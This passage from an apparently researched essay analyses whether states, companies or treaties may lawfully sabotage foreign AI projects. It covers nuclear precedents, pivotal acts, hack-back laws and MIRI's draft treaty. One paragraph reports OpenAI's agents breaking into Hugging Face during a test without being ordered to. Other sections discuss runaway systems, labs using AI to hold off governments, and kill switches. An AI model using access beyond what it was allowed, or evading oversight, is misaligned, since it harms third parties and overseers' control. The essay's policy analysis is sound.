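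| Iran, 2026 | US president and Israeli leaders | Congress within two days; US letter to UN after ten | Self-defence; "ongoing" conflict | Both chambers objected, without effect | As in 2025, with less sign of urgency | War continuing in November 2026; uranium unverified |

Israel kept quiet about its raid on Al-Kibar for more than ten years, and no government has acknowledged Stuxnet. Both attacks avoided legal condemnation and open war. A government planning to sabotage an AI project would notice this, and it may be the most dangerous lesson from past attacks. Secrecy worked in Syria partly because the evidence was good. If Israel had destroyed an ordinary factory there and kept quiet, outsiders might never have learned of the mistake, whereas they did learn of the one at Al-Shifa.

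### Limits of the nuclear analogy

Advocates of MAIM cite past attacks on nuclear programmes as precedents. Those attacks are fairly useful for understanding how governments decide to act, whom they tell and how they defend their decisions afterwards, but much less useful for judging whether an attack on an AI project would be justified or would succeed.

Iraq, Syria and Iran had all joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections. An attacker could accuse its target of breaking that promise. A breach gave other governments a reason to excuse the bombing, as they largely did in Syria's case, though it did not make the bombing lawful. The treaty could also help the target. Iraq had declared Osirak to inspectors, and the Security Council counted that in its favour. A country that trains a superintelligent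 model would break no comparable promise, and could not cite inspections as evidence of good faith.

Inspectors also let outsiders check governments' claims. They counted Iran's centrifuges and found traces of uranium in Syria after the building was gone. This was possible because nuclear material is scarce, detectable and measured in kilograms. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, but finding one does not show what a company is training on it. Unlike uranium, a finished model can also be copied.

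In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think that threats of sabotage keep the peace only while states can monitor and disrupt each other's projects. Both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but they warn that this could change. They also think laboratories would find it difficult to be secure enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing their models, yet open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. Nuclear states never had to strike that balance, because inspectors could enter by agreement.

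None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons, while the United States had them and Israel is widely believed to. Even so, Iran was able to obstruct the Strait of Hormuz, attack American bases and neighbouring states, and keep fighting for months. China could do far more damage, so the mild consequences of the raids on Iraq and Syria are weak evidence of what would follow a raid on a Chinese data centre.

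The attack on Al-Shifa, the one case unrelated to nuclear weapons, may be the closest precedent for AI. Al-Shifa was a private factory with obvious civilian uses, in a country that had not yet joined the treaty banning chemical weapons, so inspectors had no right to enter it. Foreign analysts guessed at its purpose from little evidence and were wrong about who owned it. AI projects have the same features on a larger scale. As Patell and Guest note, companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI in the United States, although the government buys from them and could form closer ties with them. A rival may also overestimate these ties. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a program that Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. A government that interprets a company's research this way could attack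 civilians to stop a weapons programme that does not exist.

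## May a company or private group act on its own?

No country's law lets a company or private group sabotage a foreign AI project on its own authority. The United States has begun to enlist private hackers against foreign criminals, but officials must approve each operation. AI developers could still be tempted to act alone, because they may notice a rival's dangerous project before any government does and may have better tools to disrupt it.

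### Pivotal acts

The most ambitious version of the idea is the "pivotal act", in which whoever first controls very capable AI uses it to stop everyone else's dangerous projects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that one careful laboratory cannot make the world safe just by building a safe system, because a less careful one could build a deadly system months or years later. The first laboratory would have to use its AI to prevent that while it had few or no competitors.

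Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is an AI that sends out microscopic machines to melt every graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip used to train most AI models. He does not recommend this, and thinks that finding chips all over the world would be a needlessly difficult task to give an AI safely. He chose an unrealistic example because he expected any realistic one to be too shocking to discuss in public. The example is meant to show roughly how powerful a system would have to be. It also shows how much a pivotal act could harm bystanders, since GPUs are also used to process medical scans and run weather forecasts.

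If a laboratory used its AI to stop other developers' projects without a major state's backing, the nearest authorities would probably arrest its staff and seize the AI, perhaps to use it themselves. The laboratory could prevent this only if its AI could also hold off governments, and then nobody could check what the laboratory did next.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objects to planning such action as well as taking it. In a 2022 post he argued that the plan does damage long before anyone can carry it out. Developers who learn that a competitor plans to disable their machines have reason to treat it as an enemy, and a laboratory willing to override everyone else's decisions is harder to trust with powerful AI. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he suggests changing humanity's course through many acts by many people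 and institutions. He accepts that this takes more coordination, but thinks it may be more practical and involve less extreme risks.

An advocate of pivotal acts would say there may be no time for Critch's alternative. If a reckless laboratory were months from building an uncontrollable system, dozens of institutions might not agree on anything soon enough. But a developer that had spent years preparing to disable its competitors would have made agreement harder. In 2023 Yudkowsky himself called for governments to halt the largest training runs by international agreement.

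### Breaking into a rival's systems

Most countries treat sabotage as a crime. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids unauthorised access to computers, including foreign computers whose use affects American commerce or communications. Intentional damage can bring ten years in prison, or life if the intruder recklessly causes a death. The Act exempts "any lawfully authorized investigative, protective or intelligence activity" of law enforcement and certain other government bodies (quoted in *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’*, a 2026 briefing by the law firm Cooley). A company acting for itself has no such exemption, and its victims can also sue it.

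Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 contains a similar ban, but separate laws let ministers authorise hacking by the intelligence services. China's Criminal Law punishes both breaking into computer systems and sabotaging them. An American company that disrupted a Chinese laboratory would therefore probably commit crimes in both the United States and China. A private group that burned down a data centre would face charges of arson and perhaps terrorism.

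Companies can lawfully disrupt other people's systems if a contract or a court allows it. A cloud provider can close the account of a customer that breaks its terms, which could stop an AI developer that rents computers from it. Microsoft has used civil lawsuits to shut down botnets, networks of computers that criminals have secretly taken over. According to IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026), Microsoft took down the Rustock botnet this way in 2011, but critics complained two years later that its action against another botnet, Citadel, had harmed innocent third parties. A judge's permission did not prevent the reported harm, and a company acting in secret would not have even that check.

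### Hack-back and letters of marque

American legislators have tried several times to give victims of hacking more freedom to respond. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which Representative Tom Graves introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, would have given victims a defence against prosecution if they entered an attacker's computers to identify the attacker or disrupt a continuing attack. Victims would have had to notify the FBI first, and could not have destroyed other people's data. Graves said the bill would let victims retrieve and destroy stolen files, so an AI company might have tried this with a stolen model. Congress never passed the bill, and a 2021 Senate bill that would only have ordered a study of the idea also failed.

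Other legislators want to revive letters of marque, the commissions that once let private ships capture enemy vessels. The US Constitution lets Congress grant them. James Madison issued more than 500 during the War of 1812, according to KSL's *Mike Lee runs bill allowing American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats*, but the United States has issued none since. Many states renounced privateering in the Paris Declaration of 1856, which the United States did not join. *Modern-day privateers* (Combs, 2026) reports that Representative David Schweikert proposed letters of marque against foreign "scam farms" in August 2025, in a bill that calls their frauds "acts of war".

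Senator Mike Lee went further on 15 July 2026 with the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* (2026). The US Senate bill would let the president commission private hackers to disrupt or seize the foreign assets of any individual, group or entity that the president holds responsible for cyberattacks on Americans. The hackers would have to post a bond and keep a log for five years, and could not knowingly target Americans. The bill would shield them from lawsuits over acts that their letter of marque expressly authorised, but it could not bind a Chinese court. It does not require anyone to report operations to Congress.

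A Chinese laboratory might qualify as a target under Lee's bill if it had stolen an American model by hacking, but not if it had only trained its own model, unless the president falsely or mistakenly blamed it for an attack. In either case, the private hacker targeting the laboratory would be acting on the president's commission. *Missed the Marque* (Hardy 2026) describes the bill as "going nowhere".

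A March 2026 cyber strategy promised to "unleash the private sector", but as IR Global notes, a strategy document does not amend a criminal statute. The main change that year was a memorandum that President Donald Trump signed on 12 August. The memorandum, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), creates a programme for vetted companies to spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups. Two directors, from the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security, must review every operation and approve it in writing. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to count as force under international law.

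The memorandum excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction, but officials must assume that a group is not excluded unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. The exclusion is therefore narrower than Hardy suggests in complaining that it leaves out the state-linked hackers who do the most damage. A private Chinese laboratory that had stolen a model might fall within the programme, even if the Chinese government supported the laboratory.

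Competitors could have some influence over which targets are chosen. Participating companies may make commercial agreements with other firms, collect information from them about threats, and use it to propose operations. An American AI developer could therefore supply evidence against a foreign competitor and gain if officials approved an attack. Participating companies must disclose these agreements to the government, which gives officials a chance to notice the conflict of interest. The annual report on the programme goes to White House officials, and the memorandum does not require that it be sent to Congress.

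It is also unclear whether the companies are safe from prosecution. The programme relies on the hacking law's exemption for government agencies, and Hardy points out that no court has ruled on whether that exemption covers a company working for one. Cooley adds that an American contract gives no immunity under foreign law. MTPR's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026) also notes that the memorandum changes none of the anti-hacking laws. DiMolfetta's *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (2026) reports that in mid-October the government was still working out how to pay and protect the companies.

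The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a pilot scheme that could be more relevant to a rival's AI project, because the scheme's supporters want help against China. Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (2026) reports that contractors would gain access to foreign systems under Cyber Command's direction but would not disrupt them. A contractor could therefore spend a year getting into a laboratory's network, and a soldier could do the damage later. Gary Brown, formerly Cyber Command's senior lawyer, warned that contractors who work from their own infrastructure could become legitimate military targets. The committee attached the scheme to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not settled by 17 November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

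| Measure | Status in November 2026 | Who chooses the target | Possible targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act | Failed | The victim | Computers used to attack the victim |
| Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act | Bill before the Senate | The president | Foreigners whom the president blames for cyberattacks on Americans |
| August 2026 memorandum | In force, with details unsettled in October | Justice and Homeland Security officials | Foreign criminal groups not wholly run by a government |
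| Senate pilot scheme | Proposed in the defence bill | Cyber Command | Systems that Cyber Command wants to enter |

Only the failed hack-back bill would have let a company choose its own target, and then only after someone had attacked it.

### When a private act counts as the state's

Under the Articles on State Responsibility, a private person's act counts as a state's own if the person acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice applied a demanding version of this test in the Nicaragua case. American support for the contra rebels was not enough to make the United States responsible for their abuses, because the Court required proof that it had "effective control" of the operations in which they committed them. A government that only invests in an AI company would therefore not be responsible under this test if the company sabotaged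 a competitor.

An operation under the August memorandum is different because officials approve and supervise it. International law would almost certainly treat it as an American operation, just as if government employees had carried it out. The United States would be responsible for any breach of the rules on force, intervention or sovereignty, and the victim might be entitled to take countermeasures.

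A government can also become responsible for a private act by adopting it afterwards. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the International Court of Justice did not find that they had initially acted for the state. But it held that the occupation became an act of the Iranian state after Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and decided to prolong it. If an American company used malware to cripple a Chinese laboratory, the United States would probably become responsible if the president defended the attack as national policy and told the company to keep the malware in place. Merely welcoming the news would probably not be enough.

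A government that had no part in the attack may still have broken its duty to keep activities on its territory from harming other states. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. The International Court of Justice did not establish who laid the mines, but in the Corfu Channel case (1949) it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known of them and gave no warning. By this reasoning, a government that learned of a company's plan to sabotage a foreign laboratory would have to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Some governments, including Israel's, doubt that this duty binds states in cyberspace.

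All these rules assume that a person decided to attack. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had ordered them to. OpenAI accepted that its agents were probably responsible, and published a technical report in August alongside outside investigations by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI answered mainly to Hugging Face and the public, and then to a Senate inquiry that, according to Axios, Josh Hawley opened in September. American hacking law punishes intentional access, so prosecutors would have trouble identifying a person who committed the crime.

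### A plea of emergency

Only states can invoke self-defence under the UN Charter, countermeasures or the plea of necessity in international law. A company's staff would have to rely on a defence in the criminal law of the country that tried them. Some courts excuse a crime that prevented a greater harm, usually only if the harm was imminent and the defendant had no lawful alternative. This defence is uncertain in American federal law, because the Supreme Court questioned in 2001 whether federal courts may recognise it without a statute.

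A British case involved something close to private action against a foreign project. In March 2003 protesters damaged equipment at Fairford, an air base in England from which American bombers were about to attack Iraq. They argued that they were preventing a crime of aggression. In *R v Jones* (2006) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the argument because aggression was not a crime under English domestic law. Lord Hoffmann added that citizens must normally leave the use of force to the state when they can call on it for help. An AI company that had weeks to prepare an intrusion would also have had time to ask the state for help.

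Juries can be more sympathetic. In 2008 a jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had painted slogans on the chimney of a coal-fired power station in Kent, after they argued that they were protecting property from climate change. Someone who sabotaged an AI project might also win over a jury. But an acquittal only spares the defendant from punishment and doesn't give anyone permission to do the same thing.

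The plea is most plausible when an AI system is already doing serious harm. A court might excuse an engineer who, after trying and failing to reach the owner, enters a foreign server without permission to stop a runaway system that is shutting down hospitals. It would be much less likely to excuse someone who disrupted a training run because the resulting model might do such things next year.

The moral argument for acting alone is stronger than the legal one. People may defend others from a murderer without waiting for official permission, and the philosopher Cécile Fabre has argued that a war can be just without a state authorising it. If a government ignored good evidence that a laboratory was about to lose control of a lethal system, it would seem harsh to require a person who could prevent the disaster to do nothing.

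But that person would have to be right, and private actors have poor means of checking whether they are. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a related problem, which they call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, the one that most overestimates its benefits is the most likely to take it. Suppose 20 AI companies watch the same harmless project, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it must attack. The chance that at least one will attack is about 64 per cent. A company would also profit from delaying a competitor, which gives it an incentive to believe the worst. Any retaliation would also affect people who had no say in the company's decision.

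These objections are weakest when the harm is visible and the intervention is brief and easy to reverse. A private actor may then have a moral justification, and perhaps a legal excuse, for stopping the harm. It has neither for a preventive campaign against a rival's research, because it would have time to warn the developers and take its evidence to a government.

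## Could an international body or a treaty authorise action?

The UN Security Council could lawfully authorise force against an AI project that had attacked nobody, but China and the United States can each veto the decision. Scholars and campaigners have proposed other bodies and a new treaty. These proposals raise a problem that governments first faced over atomic energy in 1946, when the Soviet Union refused to join a control system in which its rivals could outvote it.

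### The Security Council

The UN Security Council can act without an armed attack, which a state needs in order to claim self-defence. Article 39 of the UN Charter requires only that the Council find a "threat to the peace". The Charter does not define this phrase, and the Council's members have read it broadly. In January 1992 they declared that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was such a threat, and in September 2014 they said the same of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. The outbreak was unintentional, so the Council could presumably also act against a laboratory about to lose control of its AI system.

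The Security Council could begin with measures short of force. Article 40 would let it call for a pause in a training run while inspectors examined the project. Under Article 41 it could order every state to stop supplying the project with chips. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, it required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons under international supervision. Article 42 allows force when milder measures would be inadequate. The Charter provides for members to place troops at the Council's disposal, but none ever has, so the Council authorises willing states instead, as it did in November 1990 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. A state with such an authorisation could bomb a data centre without having to show that an attack was imminent, which is why the UN's High-level Panel wanted the Council to decide on preventive force.

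A Security Council resolution needs votes from nine of the fifteen members, and no vote against it from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. A member must abstain from Council votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute to which it is a party. This rule does not cover enforcement, so a permanent member could veto action against its own laboratories. Permanent members also use the veto to protect friendly states. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, although it had voted for the sanctions.

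Authorisation is more likely against a project in a country that no permanent member wants to protect. A permanent member can let a resolution pass by abstaining, as China did in the vote on Kuwait. The Council might also act if a great power had lost control of its own system and wanted help.

The Council's judgement has been uneven. In early 2003 the United States and Britain failed to win a resolution clearly authorising the invasion of Iraq, and the members who wanted more inspections were right to doubt the evidence. But in April 1994 the Council cut its peacekeeping force in Rwanda during the genocide. Its refusal to act against an AI project would therefore be weak evidence that the project was safe.

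### The General Assembly

If a veto blocks the Council, its members can send the matter to the General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote. In its Uniting for Peace resolution of November 1950, the Assembly claimed the power to recommend collective measures when the permanent members cannot agree. It claimed it could recommend armed force only in response to a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. An AI project that had harmed nobody would be at most a threat to the peace, so even under the powers it claimed, the Assembly could recommend only measures short of armed force.

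The UN General Assembly's recommendations do not bind states, and they provide at best a doubtful legal basis for force that would otherwise be unlawful. The Assembly could still call for an embargo on chips, as it called for an arms embargo on China in May 1951, during the Korean War. It could also ask the International Court of Justice when, if ever, a state may act first against an AI project. Since April 2022 it has met within ten working days of any veto in the Security Council, which gives other governments a chance to demand an explanation. These measures would be of little help to a government that wanted to stop a training run next week.

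### Evidence first, penalties afterwards

*The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, proposes a way to permit some preventive force without letting each state judge its own case. The proposal starts from the basic human rights of all people, including those in the country under attack. Buchanan and Keohane think a complete ban could leave people exposed to sudden mass killing, and that letting every state decide alone would invite abuse.

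Under their scheme, a government that wants to use preventive force first takes its case and evidence to the Security Council and agrees to let an impartial body review the action afterwards. If the reviewers find that the danger was not real or that the force was excessive, the government faces penalties, such as paying compensation. The scheme would also hold states to account for opposing an action that turned out to be justified. If the Council fails to act, the government may take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which would apply the same requirements before and after the attack. This would give permanent members a reason to use the veto sparingly, because the government could still go to the coalition after a veto.

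The scheme would have been useful in 1998. If the American government had expected outside chemists to test the soil around the Al-Shifa factory, and had expected to pay if they found nothing, it might have checked who owned the factory before attacking it.

AI is a harder case, partly because of the coalition's membership. If the United States asked a group of democracies for permission to sabotage a Chinese laboratory, most of the governments deciding would be American allies. China could not expect a fair hearing, or bring its own complaint about an American laboratory. The coalition would also lack legal power, since the UN Charter requires Security Council authorisation for enforcement by regional bodies. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without that authorisation, and an independent commission later called the campaign "illegal but legitimate". That judgement may reassure governments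 that trust NATO, but it is unlikely to persuade China, whose embassy in Belgrade was hit by American aircraft during the campaign.

Penalties are hard to collect from a great power. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States owed Nicaragua reparations. The United States refused to pay and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Even a penalty that a government expected to pay would do little to deter it if it was frightened. Suppose a government sees a 60 per cent chance that reviewers will condemn its attack and impose a $50 billion penalty. The expected cost of $30 billion might discourage an attack meant to win a commercial lead, but a government that expected its country's destruction would accept that cost to prevent it.

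The attack might also have destroyed evidence the reviewers would need. Inspectors could search Iraq after the invasion and establish that the alleged weapons were not there, but reviewers of a ruined training run would have to judge what an unfinished model would have become, which even its developers might not know. Submitting evidence before the attack, however, could warn the target.

No procedure would satisfy critics who think it wrong to kill people who have not attacked anyone. Buchanan and Keohane's proposal is most useful as a test of sincerity. If a government refuses to show its evidence to any neutral body, even in secret and after the attack, others have good reason to doubt its sincerity.

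### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when it alone had atomic bombs, the United States tried to remove the veto for a dangerous technology. The financier Bernard Baruch presented its plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. An international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would be punished swiftly, and Baruch insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

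Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban atomic bombs and destroy the existing ones before controls began. He rejected any change to the veto. The Soviet government had practical reasons for its position, since the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while inspectors examined Soviet industry, and most UN members tended to side with the United States. In December the Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

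Dean Acheson, who had led the earlier American study on which Baruch built, thought it was a mistake to demand punishment without a veto. It would add nothing, because punishing a great power for building bombs meant war whatever the voting rules were, and it would almost certainly make the Soviet Union reject the plan. The same reasoning applies to AI, since a UN vote would not remove China's air defences or nuclear weapons. But a rule against vetoes could work against a smaller state, and it would stop a great power from shielding an ally. The great powers would be hard to persuade to accept such a rule, especially the one that expects to be outvoted.

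### A draft treaty on superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international halt in 2023 and wanted the countries that signed to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", according to an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Two later texts put this idea into treaty language. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. MIRI's technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025.

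Both versions would ban the development of superintelligence and limit the training of AI models. Article XII, "Protective Actions", is almost the same in each. The main difference is who reviews an action afterwards.

**Trigger.** A party may act when another state, or anyone else, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits or "imminently intends" to do so. This applies even if the target has not joined the treaty. The drafters cite Article 51 of the UN Charter and speak of pre-emptive self-defence, but "imminently" refers to the start of the research, not to an attack, so most of these actions would be preventive rather than pre-emptive.

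The limits also cover AI systems far short of superintelligence. The November version forbids training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times as many. The drafters set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better algorithms will get more out of the same computing power. Under the website draft's definitions, unauthorised training above the limit counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the acting party would not need to prove what the developers wanted.

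A party must have "credible" evidence, but it does not have to show that evidence to anyone before acting. It may instead complain to the treaty's Executive Council, which can order an inspection. The host country must then open the site within 24 hours. A party that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. The drafters hope these deadlines are short enough for worried governments to wait for a ruling, though they accept that no treaty can force governments to wait.

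Pre-emptive action should be a last resort. The acting party should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in an emergency. That party decides whether there is an emergency.

**Permitted measures** range from sabotage by cyberattack to seizing chips and bombing the facilities. Article XII of *If Anyone Builds It* requires force to be necessary and proportionate, and forbids using it as a pretext for regime change or taking territory. Parties must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This is looser than the law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians, even if the mission requires them.

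**Public statement.** The acting party must announce its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, either at the start or "as soon as security permits". A government could use the second option to keep sabotage secret for a long time, but not indefinitely.

The action must stop once the treaty's institutions certify that the work has ended, the target has verifiably given up or destroyed its chips, or the acting party decides that the threat has passed.

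| Step | Who decides in the website draft | Who decides in the November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the evidence is credible | The acting party | The acting party |
| Whether to inspect first | Majority of a 15-member council, if a party asks | China and the United States together, if a party asks |
| Whether milder measures come first | The acting party | The acting party |
| Which means to use | The acting party | The acting party |
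| When to publish the statement | The acting party | The acting party |
| When the action must stop | A new international agency, or the acting party | The coalition of member states, or the acting party |
| Whether the action was justified | Majority of the council, which reports to all parties | China and the United States together |

A single government can therefore take every decision up to the attack, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. If the council finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it may call for sanctions, require the attacker to give up AI hardware, or even recommend protective actions against the attacker.

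Article III of *If Anyone Builds It* proposes a council with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. The council would decide by majority, so no member would have a veto, as Baruch also wanted. *If Anyone Builds It* would also let the council refer its recommendations to the UN General Assembly and to the Security Council, where the permanent members would have a veto. This referral power follows the example of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

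The November version gives the council only two initial members, China and the United States, and requires them to agree on every decision they initiate. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that they may remain the only members. This makes it easier to imagine either country joining, but it undermines the review. If the United States bombed a data centre in India, India could complain but would have no vote, and an adverse finding would require an American vote. The United States could also block an inspection of its own laboratories, and China would then have to leave its suspicions unresolved or act on them alone.

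### What the treaty could make lawful

Article XII might make some attacks between parties to the treaty lawful, because a state can consent to the use of force on its territory. The African Union's founding treaty is a partial precedent. It gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, but the assembly of member states has to decide first, whereas Article XII would let one party decide. The target could also argue that joining the treaty was not consent to this particular attack, especially if it denied breaking the rules.

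Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty cannot impose duties on a state without that state's agreement. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, the Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. The parties to a treaty therefore could not authorise each other to bomb a state outside it. Such an attack would still need a Security Council resolution or a valid claim of self-defence, and an AI project is not in itself an armed attack.

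The same limit applies to the clause on reprisals. Parties promise not to treat a proper protective action as provocation or aggression, and not to impose sanctions over it. A state outside the treaty has made no such promise and may defend itself against an unlawful attack. If its allies have joined the treaty, their obligations may conflict. Suppose China joined and North Korea did not, and the United States then bombed a North Korean data centre. China would have promised the coalition not to retaliate, but it also promised in a 1961 treaty to give North Korea military help against an attack.

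Calling the attack something other than aggression would not help in court. The Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory rule, such as the ban on aggression, and forbids judges to strike out only the offending clause. On a strict reading, a clause that licensed aggression would therefore void the whole agreement, including the limits on training and the inspections. A court would probably try to avoid that result by reading Article XII as covering only force that international law already permits, in which case the clause would add very little authority to use force against non-parties.

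*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires a state that wants to withdraw to give twelve months' notice and to hand over or destroy its large chip clusters. The state remains open to protective actions after it has left. The paper points out that North Korea faced sanctions for its 2006 nuclear test even though it had withdrawn from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions, and it could bind North Korea because North Korea was a UN member, so the example supports the Council's authority more than a treaty's.

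The website's other precedents have a similar weakness. It cites Stuxnet, the 2025 strikes on Iran and the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998, which had no new Security Council authorisation. These cases show that states do attack weapons programmes, but they do not establish a right to do so, and some are the cases in which that right is most disputed. The website acknowledges that its writers are not well versed in international law and want experts to review the text.

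A treaty could work through the UN Security Council, with its parties promising not to veto action against a project that inspectors had found in breach. Action the Council authorised would be lawful even against states outside the treaty, and somebody other than the attacker would have to accept the evidence first. France and Mexico proposed in 2015 that permanent members voluntarily give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity, but China, Russia and the United States have not agreed. A promise limited to AI might be easier to obtain if the United States and China both came to fear AI more than they fear each other.

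### Pretexts and nuclear-armed targets

The ban on pretexts in Article XII resembles a limit that failed in Cyprus. In a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the island's new constitutional order. If they could not agree on joint action to protect it, each could act alone with the "sole aim" of restoring it. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded in July 1974, after a coup that Greece's military government had backed. Lawyers still disagree about whether the clause permitted force. Turkish forces went on to take more than a third of the island and are still there.

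An AI treaty would offer more opportunities for such claims, because many more activities could trigger it. For example, the ban on research covers the design of more efficient AI chips. A government that wanted to damage a competitor's chip industry could claim to be preventing superintelligence, and it would be the first to judge its own evidence. The public statement would at least give others something specific to check. In the November version, though, only the two countries most likely to have made the attack would judge the evidence.

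Joining would also make a state easier to attack, because parties must gather their large clusters of chips in a limited number of declared sites. This rule is meant partly to discourage cheating, since such sites are easier to watch and to disable. A government that distrusted the other parties might fear that they would use the declarations to choose targets.

Nuclear weapons pose the hardest practical problem, and Article XII makes no exception for states that have them. The council's two initial members are nuclear powers, and each is the other's most likely target. A footnote on the website ranks one superintelligence built outside the treaty with "a mass thermonuclear exchange". If the two are equally bad, and bombing a nuclear power's data centre carries a one in five chance of starting such an exchange, the attack makes sense only if it lowers the chance of superintelligence by more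 than 20 percentage points. A raid that delays a project by six months may not do that. The website's authors probably think extinction is much worse than nuclear war, which would justify a larger risk, but only if the attack worked.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low under an international halt and high in a world where states threaten sabotage, as under MAIM. That comparison is fair as long as the great powers comply with the halt. If one of them started a forbidden training run, the other would have to decide whether to attack a nuclear-armed rival, as it would under MAIM, though with better information from inspectors and a clearer rule to cite.

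### Why the drafters put it in writing

The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no clause on bombing those who break it. The drafters wanted one in their AI treaty because it would make the incentives clearer and because they regard deterrence as central to the agreement. The threat has to deter governments that wrongly expect superintelligence to benefit them and would not be moved by warnings about extinction. Writing the rules down also lets the drafters limit the use of force and include a review. MIRI's summary adds that frightened states may take military action with or without a treaty, and that the agreement is meant to give them alternatives.

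That last argument is the best one, because if governments would attack anyway, a rule that makes them explain themselves and stop at a stated point is an improvement. But a country that hears it may be bombed for not joining has reason to build better air defences as well as to join.

The notes on withdrawal mention options that would not require bombing. American and Chinese officials could agree to put switches in each other's large chip clusters, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's. New chips could also carry locks that stop them working unless several governments keep approving their use. The drafters leave these options out because they want to keep to minimal methods of deterrence, which is hard to reconcile with allowing air strikes. Using a switch on terms its owner had agreed to would avoid most of the legal problems with Article XII, because it would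 not be force against an unwilling state. But the switch would attract hackers, and each government would have to trust the other not to use it in an unrelated dispute.
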